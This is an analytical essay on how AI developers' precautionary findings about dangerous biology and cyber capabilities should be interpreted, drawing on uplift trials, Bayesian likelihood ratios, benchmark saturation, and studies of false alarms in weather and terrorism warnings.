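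Novices do much better with AI on tasks done entirely on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, 2026) found that novices with AI were 4.16 times more accurate than novices with only the internet, with a 95% interval from 2.63 to 6.87. The study covered eight sets of tasks relevant to biosecurity, and participants had up to 13 hours for the longest ones. The models often did better alone than with a novice using them, so even on these tasks the novices were not making full use of the models.

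One explanation for the difference is that laboratory work depends on skills a chatbot can't teach. Participants in both groups of the laboratory trial rated YouTube more helpful than any single AI model. The other explanation is that the models gave bad advice, which newer models might not do.

Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, found support for the bad-advice explanation when they went back through the participants' conversations and notebooks. In the original analysis, 56 people in the AI group had asked for the right pieces of DNA and only 12 had gone on to assemble them successfully, which made the problem look like clumsy hands. But many of the 56 had asked for several pieces and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 people used both the right pieces and a suitable method in their last attempt, so the success rate for the hands-on part could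 have been as high as 41%. (The 29 may also have been the more able participants, in which case better advice would have helped the others less.)

Rodriguez and colleagues also found that models from 2026 no longer made several of the important mistakes and handled badly written questions better. If they are right, the precautionary findings of 2025 look more likely to have been false, because the early models lacked something that a novice needed. The findings of 2026 look more likely to be true, because the later models may have it.

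### The results arrive too late

In February 2026, Anthropic complained that stronger models make such studies outdated, referring to a trial it had supported but did not name. The description fits Active Site's trial, which received funding from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that includes Anthropic.

The dates support the complaint. The last session was on August 22, 2025, and the results came out on February 18, 2026. In between, Anthropic released Sonnet 4.5, Haiku 4.5, Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, published in September 2026, still cited the trial as evidence about novices in the laboratory, more than a year after the last session.

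One of the trial's authors, writing for METR (2026), noted that companies usually have days or a few weeks between finishing a model and planning its release, while this trial took four people more than a year to prepare and run. Four new frontier models came out during the trial. It cost $1.9 million, comparable to the cost of developing a leading set of biology test questions, and the author thought skilled staff were harder to find than money.

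The author proposed running a trial about every six months, covering several models at once, and relying on quick tests in between. Each trial would show how reliable the quick tests are, even if newer models had already replaced the ones tested. Adding another model costs little once the participants are in place. This seems a good answer to Anthropic's complaint, as long as a company can still tighten its safeguards after release. It would not help with a model whose weights are public, because nobody can recall them.

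Although the trial's results came late, Anthropic could have used them to say whether it now thought Opus 4 had needed ASL-3. Instead, it only called them ambiguous, which is reasonable given how few people completed the tasks.

### Why an absence of attacks doesn't settle it

A year without a biological attack may only mean that the safeguards worked. Even without safeguards, these attacks are so rare that we should expect a quiet year. Suppose, for illustration, that the chance of a serious biological attack in a given year is 2%, and that a dangerous model without safeguards would raise it to 6%. A year without an attack then has a 98% probability if the model is harmless and 94% if it is dangerous. Someone who initially thought the two equally likely should end that year about 51% sure that the model was harmless. Ten quiet years would raise that to only about 60%, and the company would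 have retired the model long before then. If safeguards prevented some of the extra attacks, the quiet years would be even weaker evidence that the model was harmless.

An attack wouldn't necessarily show whether a finding was correct either, because investigators would still have to work out whether the attacker had used the model and whether it had made a difference.

### Eighty-eight alleged false alarms

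Health and environmental regulators have faced the same difficulty for decades, and critics have often accused them of acting on imaginary dangers. Hansen and Tickner checked 88 of these accusations in *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, a chapter in a European Environment Agency report. They collected the cases from published work and from interviews with people in universities, industry, campaign groups and think tanks.

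The researchers counted a case as a false positive only if regulators had acted on a suspected risk and later evidence gave at least "high confidence", meaning 67% or more, that the risk did not exist. They looked first at reviews by international scientific bodies, then reviews by national agencies, and finally individual studies.

Only four of the 88 cases qualified as false positives. In about a third, the evidence pointed to a real risk. Critics had dismissed acid rain, for example, but it had damaged some sensitive forests. In about another third, scientists had not reached a firm conclusion, and the critics had mistaken a lack of evidence of harm for evidence of safety.

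Some of the remaining cases failed because regulators had never acted, as with the claim that the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine caused autism. Others failed because the critics had considered only one of several dangers, or had objected that a precaution would create a new risk.

Some of the four genuine false positives were discovered much sooner than others. In 1976 the US government set out to vaccinate the whole population against swine flu after an outbreak among soldiers at an army base. About 40 million people got the vaccine, and some died as a result. The expected epidemic never came, and officials knew this almost as soon as the flu season ended.

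Food irradiation took longer to clear of suspicion. American regulators withdrew permission to irradiate canned bacon in 1968, after animal studies suggested harm, and scientists didn't broadly agree that irradiated food was safe until a World Health Organization review in 1981. Saccharin carried a cancer warning from 1977, and to clear it, scientists had to discover that it causes bladder cancer in rats through a process that doesn't seem to apply to people. In the last case, a crop disease returned in 1971 but did far less damage than officials had feared.

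Hansen and Tickner concluded that fear of false positives is misplaced. Cox (2007), in *Regulatory False Positives*, had already objected to an earlier version of the analysis. He argued that its criteria could label a risk "real" without demonstrated harm, for example by treating deliberately cautious assumptions as facts. A researcher using such criteria could miss false positives.

Cox's objection is a good reason to doubt how many of the risks were real. It has less force against the cases that Hansen and Tickner left undecided. Moving some of the "real" risks into that group would add uncertainty but no proven false alarms. His warning also applies to OpenAI's adjusted test scores. Counting every refusal as a correct answer is a sensible precaution, but it means that Astra's 90% doesn't measure what it knows.

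Four out of 88, or about 5%, is not regulators' overall error rate, because the list contained only cases that someone had complained about, and nobody counted all the precautions that regulators had taken. The more useful lesson for AI is that calling a finding a false positive requires positive evidence of safety. By that standard, the finding about Opus 4 is still undecided. The laboratory trial did not give high confidence that the model was harmless, and the researchers thought it more likely than not that AI had helped a little.

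### The tally so far

The table counts a finding as confirmed only if the developer later said that the same model had reached the threshold.

| Way of counting | Confirmed | Withdrawn | Unresolved |
|---|---|---|---|
| First time a company applied a threshold | 1 (Astra) | 0 | 3 (Opus 4, ChatGPT agent, GPT-5.3-Codex) |
| Every model with a precautionary finding | 1 (Astra) | 0 | At least 21 |

Astra is listed as confirmed because of cybersecurity, although its biology label is unresolved. GPT-5.3-Codex is harder to classify because OpenAI later assessed a more capable model as High in cybersecurity. But in September 2026 OpenAI still described GPT-5.3-Codex, the February model, as one it had "treated as" High, which is precautionary wording.

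The zeros are the least certain numbers in the table. The announcements, system cards and summaries behind the counts contain no withdrawals, but a company could drop a label without saying so when it releases a new model. The closest case to a downgrade came in July 2026, when Anthropic returned to uncertain wording about the basic weapons threshold after a firmer statement about Sonnet 5, but it kept the safeguards in place. Its 2025 decision to clear Haiku 4.5 isn't a withdrawal, because that model had never carried a finding.

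The single confirmed finding is not enough to conclude that developers are usually right, because true findings about cyberattacks are the easiest to settle and false ones about biology are probably the hardest. To withdraw its finding about Opus 4, Anthropic would need a larger laboratory trial of a model it has already retired. Even if the result were clear, Anthropic could only remove safeguards from a model that nobody uses, and the safeguards on its newer models would stay in place.

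## How much does "cannot rule out" tell an observer?

Developers rarely resolve their precautionary findings, so outsiders have to decide what each finding means. That depends on how likely the developer was to report the same finding for a model that lacked the capability. A developer that flags almost everything may be acting sensibly, but its flags carry little information.

### Two standards of evidence

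A model is "capable" here if it really has the dangerous capability. An assessment's sensitivity is the share of capable models that it flags, and its false-positive rate is the share of other models that it flags. The likelihood ratio of a flag is the sensitivity divided by the false-positive rate. If the ratio is 1, a flag is equally likely whether or not the model is capable, so it should change nobody's mind. The likelihood ratio of an all-clear is the share of capable models that the assessment clears divided by the share of other models that it clears. The closer this ratio is to zero, the more informative the all-clear is.

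To apply Bayes' rule, the observer expresses their earlier belief as odds, multiplies those odds by the likelihood ratio and converts the result to a probability.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that 200 of 1,000 new models have a certain capability, so each model has a 20% chance of having it before testing. One developer flags a model only when the evidence shows the capability. It catches 70% of the capable models and wrongly flags 5% of the others. A second developer flags every model for which it cannot rule the capability out. It catches 98% of the capable models but also flags half of the others.

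| | "Shown" | "Cannot rule out" |
|---|---|---|
| Capable models flagged, out of 200 | 140 | 196 |
| Other models flagged, out of 800 | 40 | 400 |
| Chance that a flagged model is capable | 78% | 33% |
| Chance that a cleared model is capable | 7% | 1% |
| Likelihood ratio of a flag | 14 | 1.96 |
| Likelihood ratio of an all-clear | 0.32 | 0.04 |

A 20% chance is odds of 1 to 4. Multiplying by 1.96 gives odds of about 1 to 2, or 33%. The second developer's flag should therefore make an observer somewhat more worried, but the model is still probably harmless.

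The second developer's all-clear is far more informative than its flag. *Data processing of qualitative results from an interlaboratory comparison* applies a rule of thumb from medicine to tests for a plant disease. The rule treats likelihood ratios above 10 or below 0.1 as strong and often conclusive evidence. Only the first developer's flag and the second developer's all-clear meet that standard. Outsiders may have learned more from Anthropic's decision to clear Claude Haiku 4.5 in autumn 2025 than from its decision to flag Claude Sonnet 4.5 a few weeks earlier, although a small model was less likely to reach the threshold in the first place.

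The two developers could be running the same tests and differ only in that the second uses a lower cutoff. Signal-detection theory, which studies yes-or-no decisions based on noisy evidence, distinguishes how well a test separates two groups from where the decision-maker sets the cutoff. If scores in both groups follow bell curves of the same width, the rates in the table imply that the groups' averages are about two standard deviations apart under either developer's standard.

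### When nearly every model passes

Tests can also lose their ability to separate the groups without anyone choosing a lower bar. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) calls a benchmark saturated when the top models' scores are too close to tell apart statistically and are near the highest score anyone has reached. The researchers compared the gap between the best and fifth-best models with the margin of error on 60 widely used text benchmarks, and found that nearly half showed saturation. Older benchmarks were more likely to be saturated, and keeping the questions private made little difference.

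Dangerous-capability tests have had the same problem. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 reported that the model saturated all the company's cybersecurity tests. It solved almost every problem in one set when given 30 attempts at each. Anthropic concluded that its existing tests could no longer track progress or give meaningful signals about future models.

Suppose the second developer's tests become so easy for new models that they flag 95% of the harmless ones, while still missing 2% of the capable ones. The likelihood ratio of a flag falls to 98 divided by 95, or 1.03, and an observer who started at 20% should move to 20.5%. The developer now flags 956 of the 1,000 models. Of the 44 it clears, 4 are capable, or 9%, so all-clears are rare and also less reliable than before.

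Sometimes the developer could fix this by raising the pass mark. In July 2026, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 reported scores of 45% for Sonnet 5, 47% for Opus 4.8, 56% for Mythos 5 and 59% for Opus 5 on the virology questions with images. These scores still give some indication of which model knows more virology, but all four models easily beat Anthropic's mark for notable capability, which is the expert average of 22.1%. A higher mark would separate them, but nobody knows which score, if any, marks the point where a model can help an amateur build a weapon.

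If capable and harmless models get similar scores, no pass mark will separate them well. When a test flags 98% of capable models and 95% of harmless ones, the two groups' average scores are only about 0.4 standard deviations apart. A developer that raised the pass mark until it wrongly flagged 5% of harmless models would catch only about 11% of capable ones.

Harder tests are the obvious answer, but they take time to write and check. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) therefore investigates whether transcripts of models working on saturated tests can help predict how the models would do on harder ones. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) concludes that current tests are generally "not yet sufficient to rule out a given harmful capability". A developer that acts on this conclusion has to flag nearly every leading model.

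### Why a sound policy can be wrong most of the time

Whether to flag a model depends on costs as well as probabilities. Let p be the chance that the model is capable, C_u the cost of safeguards that turn out to be unneeded, and C_m the cost of a miss. Flagging the model carries an expected cost of (1 − p) × C_u, and leaving it unflagged carries an expected cost of p × C_m. Flagging is cheaper when

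p > C_u / (C_u + C_m).

If a miss is 20 times as bad as unneeded safeguards, the cut-off for flagging a model is a 1/21 chance (about 5%) that it is harmful. A developer following this rule should flag a model that is 90% likely to be harmless. If most of its models are like that, most of its flags will be false, even though each decision to flag was right.

Doctors have had a version of this rule since 1975. *The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) gives it as 1 / (1 + B/H), where B is the net benefit of treating someone who has the disease and H is the net harm of treating someone who doesn't. According to the paper, doctors have not used the rule widely, partly because its cut-offs seem implausible compared with what they do in practice.

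Tuberculous meningitis shows why someone would accept such low cut-offs, since it kills nearly everyone who goes untreated and the rapid tests miss many cases. Boyles, Lynen and colleagues (2020) explain in *Decision-making in the diagnosis of tuberculous meningitis* that a positive result often confirms the disease, but a negative one often isn't enough to justify withholding treatment. They cite a study of adults with HIV in which clinicians were willing to wait if a very stable patient's chance of having the disease was below about 51%, but would treat a very unstable patient at almost any probability.

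In the invented example, a cut-off of 5% justifies safeguards for every model that the second developer flagged. It also justifies them for the models that the first developer cleared, because each still had a 7% chance of being capable. A developer that waited for proof would leave models without safeguards that its own cut-off justifies. Only the second developer's all-clear justifies going without safeguards, because each model it cleared had a 1% chance of being capable.

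Even passing the second developer's checks stops being useful evidence once capable models become common. If at least 56% of new models were capable, a model that passed would still have at least a 5% chance of being capable, so the developer should apply safeguards whatever the result. Boyles and colleagues describe the equivalent threshold in medicine, above which a test can no longer change the decision to treat.

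Developers may already be thinking this way. In the Opus 5 system card, Anthropic explained that when the necessary safeguards are in place, "precisely determining whether the threshold has been crossed is less consequential", so it may discuss the question in less detail. But a government deciding whether to regulate other companies still needs to know whether the threshold has been crossed, and the developer now has little reason to find out.

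All of this depends on the ratio of 20 to 1, which is a guess. The harm from a miss should include only what safeguards would have prevented, which is less than the whole catastrophe if the safeguards would only partly work. The burden of unneeded safeguards would rise sharply if they delayed a release by months. At a ratio of 4 to 1, the cut-off would be 20%.

### Adding the cost of lost trust

A false flag may also make people less likely to respond to the next one. The simplest way to include this is to add a penalty T to each false flag, which changes the cut-off to (C_u + T) / (C_u + T + C_m). With C_u at 1 and C_m at 20, the cut-off changes with T as follows.

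| Cost of lost trust (T) | Cut-off for flagging |
|---|---|
| 0 | 5% |
| 1 | 9% |
| 4 | 20% |
| 20 | 51% |

Misses damage trust too. If T is 4 but a miss would add a further 20 in lost trust, the cut-off falls from 20% back to 11%. Anyone who argues that developers should flag less to protect their credibility has to show that false alarms damage it more than a disaster they failed to warn about would.

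Roulston and Smith (2004), in *The Boy Who Cried Wolf Revisited*, built a fuller model for weather warnings. They began with the fable, estimating that each response cost six villagers an hour's work, or $60, and that a wolf would eat $600 worth of sheep. The boy should therefore have called for help whenever he thought the chance of a wolf was above 10%, and as many as 90% of his alarms could have been false.

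They then assumed that people obey fewer warnings when the forecaster sets a lower probability cut-off for issuing them. In their simplest version, every forecast probability is equally common and the share of people who comply equals the cut-off, so if the forecaster warns at 10%, 10% of people comply. The best cut-off is then about 58%, even if taking precautions costs almost nothing. This is close to the 60% that Britain's Met Office used for early warnings of severe weather.

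The result is sensitive to the assumptions. In a more flexible version, with a precaution that cost 1% of the possible loss, the best cut-off was about 30% if false alarms put people off only slightly and confident forecasts were common. Using that cut-off instead of 1% cut expected costs by more than half. When dangerous events were rare and people were very intolerant of false alarms, raising the cut-off saved less than 5%, because people ignored nearly everything except near-certain forecasts, which the forecaster could seldom make. Roulston and Smith also admitted that the effect of false alarms on compliance was poorly understood.

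Their model doesn't fit AI developers in one important respect. A weather forecaster needs other people to act, while a developer can apply its own safeguards whether or not anyone believes the warning. Lost trust is therefore a reason to be more selective about asking governments and other companies to respond, but a much weaker reason to limit safeguards. A developer could reasonably apply safeguards at a 5% probability and raise a public alarm only at 50%, but it would need a separate announcement for each.

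### Learning from a developer's record

An observer can also learn what share of a developer's precautionary findings turn out to be true. A Beta distribution can represent the observer's uncertainty about that share. Beta(2,2) describes someone who initially thinks about half are true but isn't very sure. Each confirmation adds one to the first number, and each withdrawal adds one to the second. The average estimate is the first number divided by the sum of the two.

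After one confirmation and three withdrawals, the observer's distribution is Beta(3,5), and its average falls from 0.5 to 0.375. With only four cases, the 95% range is still wide, from about 0.10 to 0.71. Unresolved findings count as neither confirmations nor withdrawals, so ten of them alone would leave the average at 0.5. The real record is one confirmation, for OpenAI, and no withdrawals, so an observer's average would rise to 0.6 for OpenAI and stay at 0.5 for Anthropic.

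Whether a fall to 0.375 should count against a developer depends on what the developer claimed. If each of four findings had a 33% chance of being true, as in the "cannot rule out" example, and the cases were independent, at least three would prove false about 60% of the time. If the developer had presented the same four as "shown", with a 78% chance each, at least three would prove false only about 4% of the time. An observer who doesn't know which claim the developer made can't tell whether it was being cautious or inaccurate.

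The calculation also assumes that true and false findings are equally likely to be resolved, although false ones seem harder to settle. Combining findings on successive models causes a further problem. The medical guide *Likelihood ratios* explains that the likelihood ratios from several tests can be multiplied together. Suppose that five similar models are either all capable or all harmless, and each receives a precautionary flag with a ratio of 1.96. Multiplying the ratios gives about 29, which would raise an initial 20% chance that the models are capable to 88%. But that works only if the flags are independent, meaning that an error in one doesn't make errors in the others more likely. If all five come from the same tests, the first flag makes the other four almost inevitable, and the chance should stay close to the 33% that one flag gives.

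Anthropic's biology findings are much closer to the second case. For Opus 5, Anthropic reused three existing tests of whether a model can help with known biological weapons, changing them only to keep the software working, and ran no human trials or expert sessions. It justified the flag by noting that Opus 5 was more capable than models such as Sonnet 4.6, which it had "conservatively treated" as having the capability.

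The same caution applies to withdrawals. If a developer found one flaw in a test and withdrew three findings because of it, the observer should count them as roughly one mistake. The estimate would then be Beta(3,3), and its average would return to 0.5.

### Separate labels and published probabilities

Roulston and Smith recommend publishing probabilities. A forecaster who issues only a yes-or-no warning has to guess what precautions cost the audience and how many false alarms it will tolerate. With a probability, people can apply their own cut-offs. A 33% chance that a model is capable would be ample reason for its developer to add safeguards, but a legislature considering an expensive emergency law might want 50%. If the developer says only that it "cannot rule out" the capability, the legislature learns only that the chance is above whatever level the developer considers negligible.

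Current practice falls far short of this. Axios (2026) reported in *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* that Anthropic had raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". Readers can see the direction of the change but not its size. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored one developer's framework 10% for how far it defined its thresholds in numbers.

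Anthropic's changing wording on weapons also makes it hard to tell precautionary findings from confirmed ones. In the system card for Mythos 5, Anthropic wrote that it would "treat the model as having" the ability to help people with basic training make known weapons. For Mythos 5.1, it wrote "we judge that the model has" this ability, but said it held that judgement with some uncertainty. An outsider can't tell whether the evidence had improved or only the wording had changed. The difference would be clear if Anthropic had to label each finding as precautionary or confirmed and name any earlier finding it relied on.

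Probabilities would give observers information that labels leave out. Anthropic judged Mythos 5 to be below its higher threshold, which covers help with new kinds of weapons, but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". The official answer was still "not crossed". If Anthropic had published probabilities, governments could have seen a rise from, say, 5% to 30% and known that the next model might well cross the threshold.

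People can misunderstand numbers too. In *The Parable of the Boy Who Cried 5% Chance of Wolf*, the villagers find no wolf and decide that the boy's probabilities were wrong. This is a reason to publish a probability together with plain advice on how the audience should respond, a combination that did well in an experiment by Bolton and Katok (2018), in *Cry Wolf or Equivocate?*

A more serious objection is false precision. Medical researchers can estimate a test's sensitivity by trying it on patients diagnosed in some other way, but there is no set of AI models already known to be able or unable to help an amateur build a biological weapon. The starting probability is also a matter of opinion, a problem that *Subjectivity of pre-test probability value* discusses in medicine. After the same "cannot rule out" flag, an observer who began at 5% would put the chance of capability at 9%, while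 one who began at 50% would put it at 66%.

How much this matters depends on the field. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) argues for thresholds based on measurable probabilities and tied to actual harms. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) would base misuse thresholds on expected harm. It proposes a minimum threshold for cyberattacks despite considerable uncertainty. It finds that biology has less data and lacks a key input, expert estimates of how much a model helps at each stage of making a weapon.

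But a developer still makes a judgement about probability when it doesn't publish a number. If it thinks a miss is 20 times as bad as unneeded safeguards, and releases a model without them, it is implicitly putting the chance that the model has the capability below 5%. It could publish a range. Even 10% to 50% would be useful, because the whole range is above the cut-off for safeguards and nearly all of it is below what a legislature might require. It could also publish its starting estimate separately from its view of the tests, so that readers who disagree with one could still use the other.

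Publishing a number also creates legal exposure. If a company wrote that its model had a 30% chance of being able to help an amateur make a biological weapon, and someone later used the model that way, the estimate could become evidence that the company knew the risk. Anthropic lists legal compliance among its reasons for redacting parts of its risk reports. In a June 2026 policy proposal, Anthropic (2026) recommended that developers publish such reports at least every six months. But it also recommended that complying with federal rules should not by itself protect developers from liability under state law.

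A company that says "we cannot rule it out" has already shown that it knew of the danger, so publishing a numerical estimate would only add to the legal exposure it already has. The larger worry is that lawyers would push the published estimate down or discourage anyone from making one. Outside reviewers could reduce that pressure by giving their own estimates. METR (2026) has already published an external review of what Anthropic's February 2026 risk report said about automated research.

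Separate labels avoid most of these difficulties. They don't require a number, and they reveal little beyond a judgement the developer has already made. A developer could adopt the labels for its next release and start publishing probabilities in cybersecurity, where it is most likely to find out whether its probabilities were right.

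## Do repeated false alarms make people stop responding?

False alarms probably make people somewhat less likely to act on later warnings, but most of the evidence comes from weather forecasting, and the studies disagree about whether the effect is large enough to matter. Roulston and Smith had to assume how quickly people lose patience with a forecaster, but other researchers have tried to measure it. Fewer studies look at warnings that stay in force for years without anyone learning whether they were right, as most precautionary findings have so far.

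### Cancelled shocks

The psychologist Shlomo Breznitz ran the classic experiments and described them in his 1984 book *Cry Wolf*. He told volunteers that they would get a strong electric shock at a certain time, and let them watch a clock as the moment approached. None had felt the shock before. Breznitz then cancelled the shock. He measured fear by heart rate and skin conductance, which increases with sweating.

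Volunteers threatened with a shock reacted less fearfully if an earlier threat had proved to be a false alarm. Their fear fell more when the cancelled shock had seemed likely and when the new threat closely resembled the earlier one. Explaining afterwards why the shock had been cancelled did not restore the threat's credibility.

Because fear doesn't always lead to action, Breznitz also gave volunteers a way to protect themselves. They got three warnings in a row and had a total of three minutes to respond. Most of those who protected themselves did so as soon as the first warning began. This suggests that people decide quickly, perhaps relying more on what they already think of the source than on the later warnings. But a laboratory shock is an artificial danger, and Breznitz did not extend his results to natural disasters.

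### Tornado warnings

The US National Weather Service issues tornado warnings often enough for researchers to study false alarms outside the laboratory. It counts a warning as false if no tornado touches down in the warned area while the warning is in force. Over one five-year period, the national false-alarm ratio, which is the share of warnings that are false, was 74%. This ratio differs from a test's false-positive rate, which is the share of harmless cases that the test flags.

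Simmons and Sutter (2009), in *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, analysed casualties from US tornadoes between 1986 and 2004. Tornadoes killed and injured more people in areas where a larger share of warnings had been false. When that share was one standard deviation higher, expected deaths were 12% to 29% higher and expected injuries 14% to 32% higher. The pattern held when they measured the share over different areas and periods.

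Simmons and Sutter's study is the strongest evidence that false alarms do serious harm, but it is indirect because they counted casualties and did not observe whether people took shelter. They tried to control for other influences, but places where forecasters find tornadoes hard to identify may also be dangerous for reasons missing from the data.

Warning less often would reduce false alarms, but forecasters would also miss more tornadoes and give people less time to take cover. Simmons and Sutter estimated that false alarms and warning times had about equal effects on casualties, so they expected no gain from trading one against the other. Forecasters later adopted "a higher threshold for warning" anyway, according to the Christian Science Monitor's *Tornado watchers are missing more storms, giving shorter notice*. Simmons told the newspaper that reducing false alarms had merit, despite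 the risk of missing a storm.

*Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect* (Trainor, Nagele and colleagues, 2015) reports on 804 telephone interviews with households, conducted between 2008 and 2010 within weeks of 17 tornadoes or tornado warnings. When asked how common false alarms were on a scale from 1 to 10, 65% of people answered 1 or 2, although the official false alarm ratio was above 50% in most of the areas. The official ratio did not predict people's answers once the researchers allowed for other factors. People who trusted their local forecasters more thought false alarms were rarer.

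Yet the official false-alarm ratio did predict what people had done. Trainor and colleagues' estimates imply that if a county's ratio was ten percentage points higher, the odds that someone took any protective action were 18% lower, and the odds of taking shelter rather than doing nothing were 39% lower. If 60% of people took some action in a county with a ratio of 60%, about 50% would do so in a similar county with a ratio of 80%. That drop is substantial, but lacking a family emergency plan had about the same effect on the odds of acting as a ratio nearly 40 points higher.

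Strangely, false alarms seemed to change people's behaviour without changing their estimates of how often false alarms happen. People may pick up habits from their neighbours without keeping count of the warnings. But the result may instead reflect other differences between the counties. Everyone interviewed about the same storm was assigned the same county ratio, so the 804 interviews effectively compare only 17 places. The survey's response rate was only 11%, and most of the events involved a real tornado, which could have made people think better of the warnings. Trainor and colleagues thought this was the first direct evidence that false alarms affect protective behaviour, but they urged "significant caution" in interpreting it.

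*Cry Wolf Effect?* (Lim, Liu and Egnoto, 2019) did not find the same link in the southeastern United States. Neither the official false-alarm ratio nor the number of warnings predicted whether people protected themselves. People who thought false alarms were more common were more likely to take shelter. This may be because people who follow the weather closely notice more false alarms and also take the next warning more seriously.

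Trainor and colleagues note that earlier studies of hurricanes and floods mostly found no effect either. In one of these, Dow and Cutter compared evacuations before two hurricanes that reached North Carolina in 1996 and saw no decline before the second. But they had not measured people's trust in the warnings before the first hurricane, so they could have missed an earlier loss of confidence.

The studies disagree partly because they measure different outcomes. Simmons and Sutter used casualties, while Trainor and colleagues asked about recent behaviour. In *False Alarms and Missed Events*, Ripberger, Silva and colleagues (2015) linked errors in tornado warnings to trust in the National Weather Service, and linked that trust to how people said they would respond in future. They found that false alarms could reduce people's willingness to respond, but people may respond differently in a real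 tornado than they say they would. They also examined missed tornadoes, which can damage trust too.

The evidence fits a modest drop in people's responses to alarms better than no drop or a collapse. The size of the drop is uncertain because the two studies that found the largest effects both compared places that may differ in more than their false alarm rates.

### Does it help to state the probability?

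An experiment avoids that problem by randomly assigning people to different false-alarm rates. LeClerc and Joslyn (2015), in *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather-Related Decision Making*, used one to compare two ways a forecaster could keep people's trust. The forecaster could issue fewer warnings, as Roulston and Smith had suggested, or keep the same warnings and add the probability of the event.

*Communicating Weather and Climate Uncertainty* (LeClerc, 2014) gives the full results. Students at the University of Washington played the manager of a road maintenance company and decided on each of 60 nights whether to salt the roads. Salting cost $1,000 in play money, and leaving the roads unsalted on a freezing night cost $5,000, so salting was worthwhile whenever the chance of freezing was above 20%.

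Software gave every participant a temperature forecast and advised all but a control group whether to salt. It recommended salting when the chance of freezing was at least 10%, 20%, 30% or 40%, depending on the participant's group. Half the participants at each cut-off also saw the probability of freezing. LeClerc analysed the results of 354 people, about 40 in each group.

The table gives participants' average trust on a scale from 1 to 6, and the average expected cost of their decisions per night.

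| Cut-off for advising salt | Nights with that advice, out of 60 | False alarms | Trust: advice only | Trust: probability added | Cost: advice only | Cost: probability added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 56 | 68% | 2.29 | 2.38 | $1,084 | $1,028 |
| 20% | 45 | 64% | 2.42 | 2.83 | $1,050 | $991 |
| 30% | 30 | 60% | 2.69 | 2.77 | $1,033 | $994 |
| 40% | 15 | 53% | 2.57 | 2.94 | $1,042 | $997 |

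The 10% cut-off is the most relevant to AI because software that recommends salting on 56 nights out of 60 is much like a developer that flags nearly every new model. Although the advice was cautious, following it every night would have had an expected cost of about $960, compared with $920 for the best possible advice. But participants who got only the advice second-guessed it, and their costs averaged $1,084, the same as the control group, which received no advice.

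Adding the probability reduced that cost to $1,028, which removed nearly half of the loss from second-guessing. At the 20% cut-off, adding it made people more likely to follow the advice and improved their decisions. Raising the cut-off from 20% to 30% without stating the probability did not significantly change trust, compliance or decisions.

The evidence that probabilities protect trust is weaker. Across all four cut-offs, adding the probability raised average trust from 2.49 to 2.74 on a six-point scale. At the 10% cut-off, where false alarms were most common, the gain was only 0.09. The groups were too small to conclude much from the difference between these gains, but nothing in the results suggests that probabilities stop false alarms from eroding trust. They seem to help mainly by letting people make better decisions when they don't fully trust the advice.

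Issuing very few warnings also caused problems. At the 40% cut-off, people trusted the software about as much as at 20% or 30%, but they followed its advice less, probably because it advised against salting the roads on nights with a one-in-three chance of ice.

LeClerc and Joslyn concluded that false alarms may be "a subtle contributing factor" when people ignore weather warnings, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *Bad Weather Warnings Most Effective If Probability Included, New Research Suggests*. They tested only false-alarm ratios between 53% and 68%, so their experiment doesn't show what happens when nearly every warning is false. Participants also had 60 chances to learn how reliable the software was, whereas an official following AI has had one resolved finding to learn from.

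### Warnings that stay in force

Australians hear about the danger of bushfires every year, but a disaster like the fires of 2009, which killed 173 people, happens only once every few decades. Brenda Mackie studied how people in fire-prone areas cope with this, and the Bushfire CRC's *Warning fatigue is not a myth* summarises the results. Warning fatigue made people pay less attention to warnings and affected how they responded. It was worst at the beginning of the fire season and then declined. Mackie connected this to unofficial warnings, such as winter media reports about the coming season, which had apparently made some people tired of the subject before the official warnings started.

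In 2002 the United States introduced a standing public warning level for terrorism, with five colours from green for a low risk of attack to red for a severe one. The government never lowered the level to green or blue, so yellow became the default, as FEDweek's *Federal Manager's Daily Report* pointed out. In 2006, after the discovery of a plot to blow up airliners flying from Britain, officials raised the level for aviation to red and then lowered it to orange. The Associated Press (2009) reported that they had not changed the level since. In November 2010 the Department of Homeland Security's *Homeland Security Advisory System* page still listed orange for airlines and yellow for the country as a whole.

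In 2009, the department asked a task force of 17 politicians, police executives and security experts to review the system. Truthdig's *Terror Alerts Stuck on Yellow* quotes the task force as finding public "indifference" at best and "a disturbing lack of public confidence" at worst. Critics had also complained that the government used the scale as a political tool. The public could not easily check this because it usually could not see the intelligence behind a change.

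Still, the task force thought a terrorism advisory system had "enduring merit", according to *Report Recommends Simpler Homeland Security Advisory System* (2009). It distinguished between two audiences, the general public and institutions. The colours were still useful to institutions because police forces and other agencies had procedures tied to each level, which they could follow even if the public had stopped paying attention.

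The task force recommended cutting the scale to three levels. It also asked for written criteria for issuing an alert or changing the level, and for the department to publish supporting information with each alert, according to an extract published by Security Debrief. AI developers have written criteria for applying stronger safeguards but much vaguer criteria for removing them, as the case of Claude Opus 4 showed.

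In 2011 the department replaced the colours with the National Terrorism Advisory System, which issues alerts about specific threats, each with an expiry date. An alert ends unless officials decide to extend it, whereas the old colour level stayed in place until they changed it.

### What carries over to AI

It is usually clear within the hour whether a tornado warning was right, although nobody officially tells the public when one was false. Most precautionary findings about AI models remain unresolved, and no developer has openly withdrawn one. The public has therefore rarely seen an AI warning proved false and then followed by another, which is the situation Breznitz and the tornado researchers studied. The colour scale is a closer comparison, because people stopped paying attention to the yellow level without anyone having shown that it was wrong.

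The weather studies also look at people deciding whether to act on someone else's warning. A developer applying its own safeguards is more like a police force whose procedures are tied to a colour-coded alert level, because it can keep applying those safeguards after the public has lost interest.

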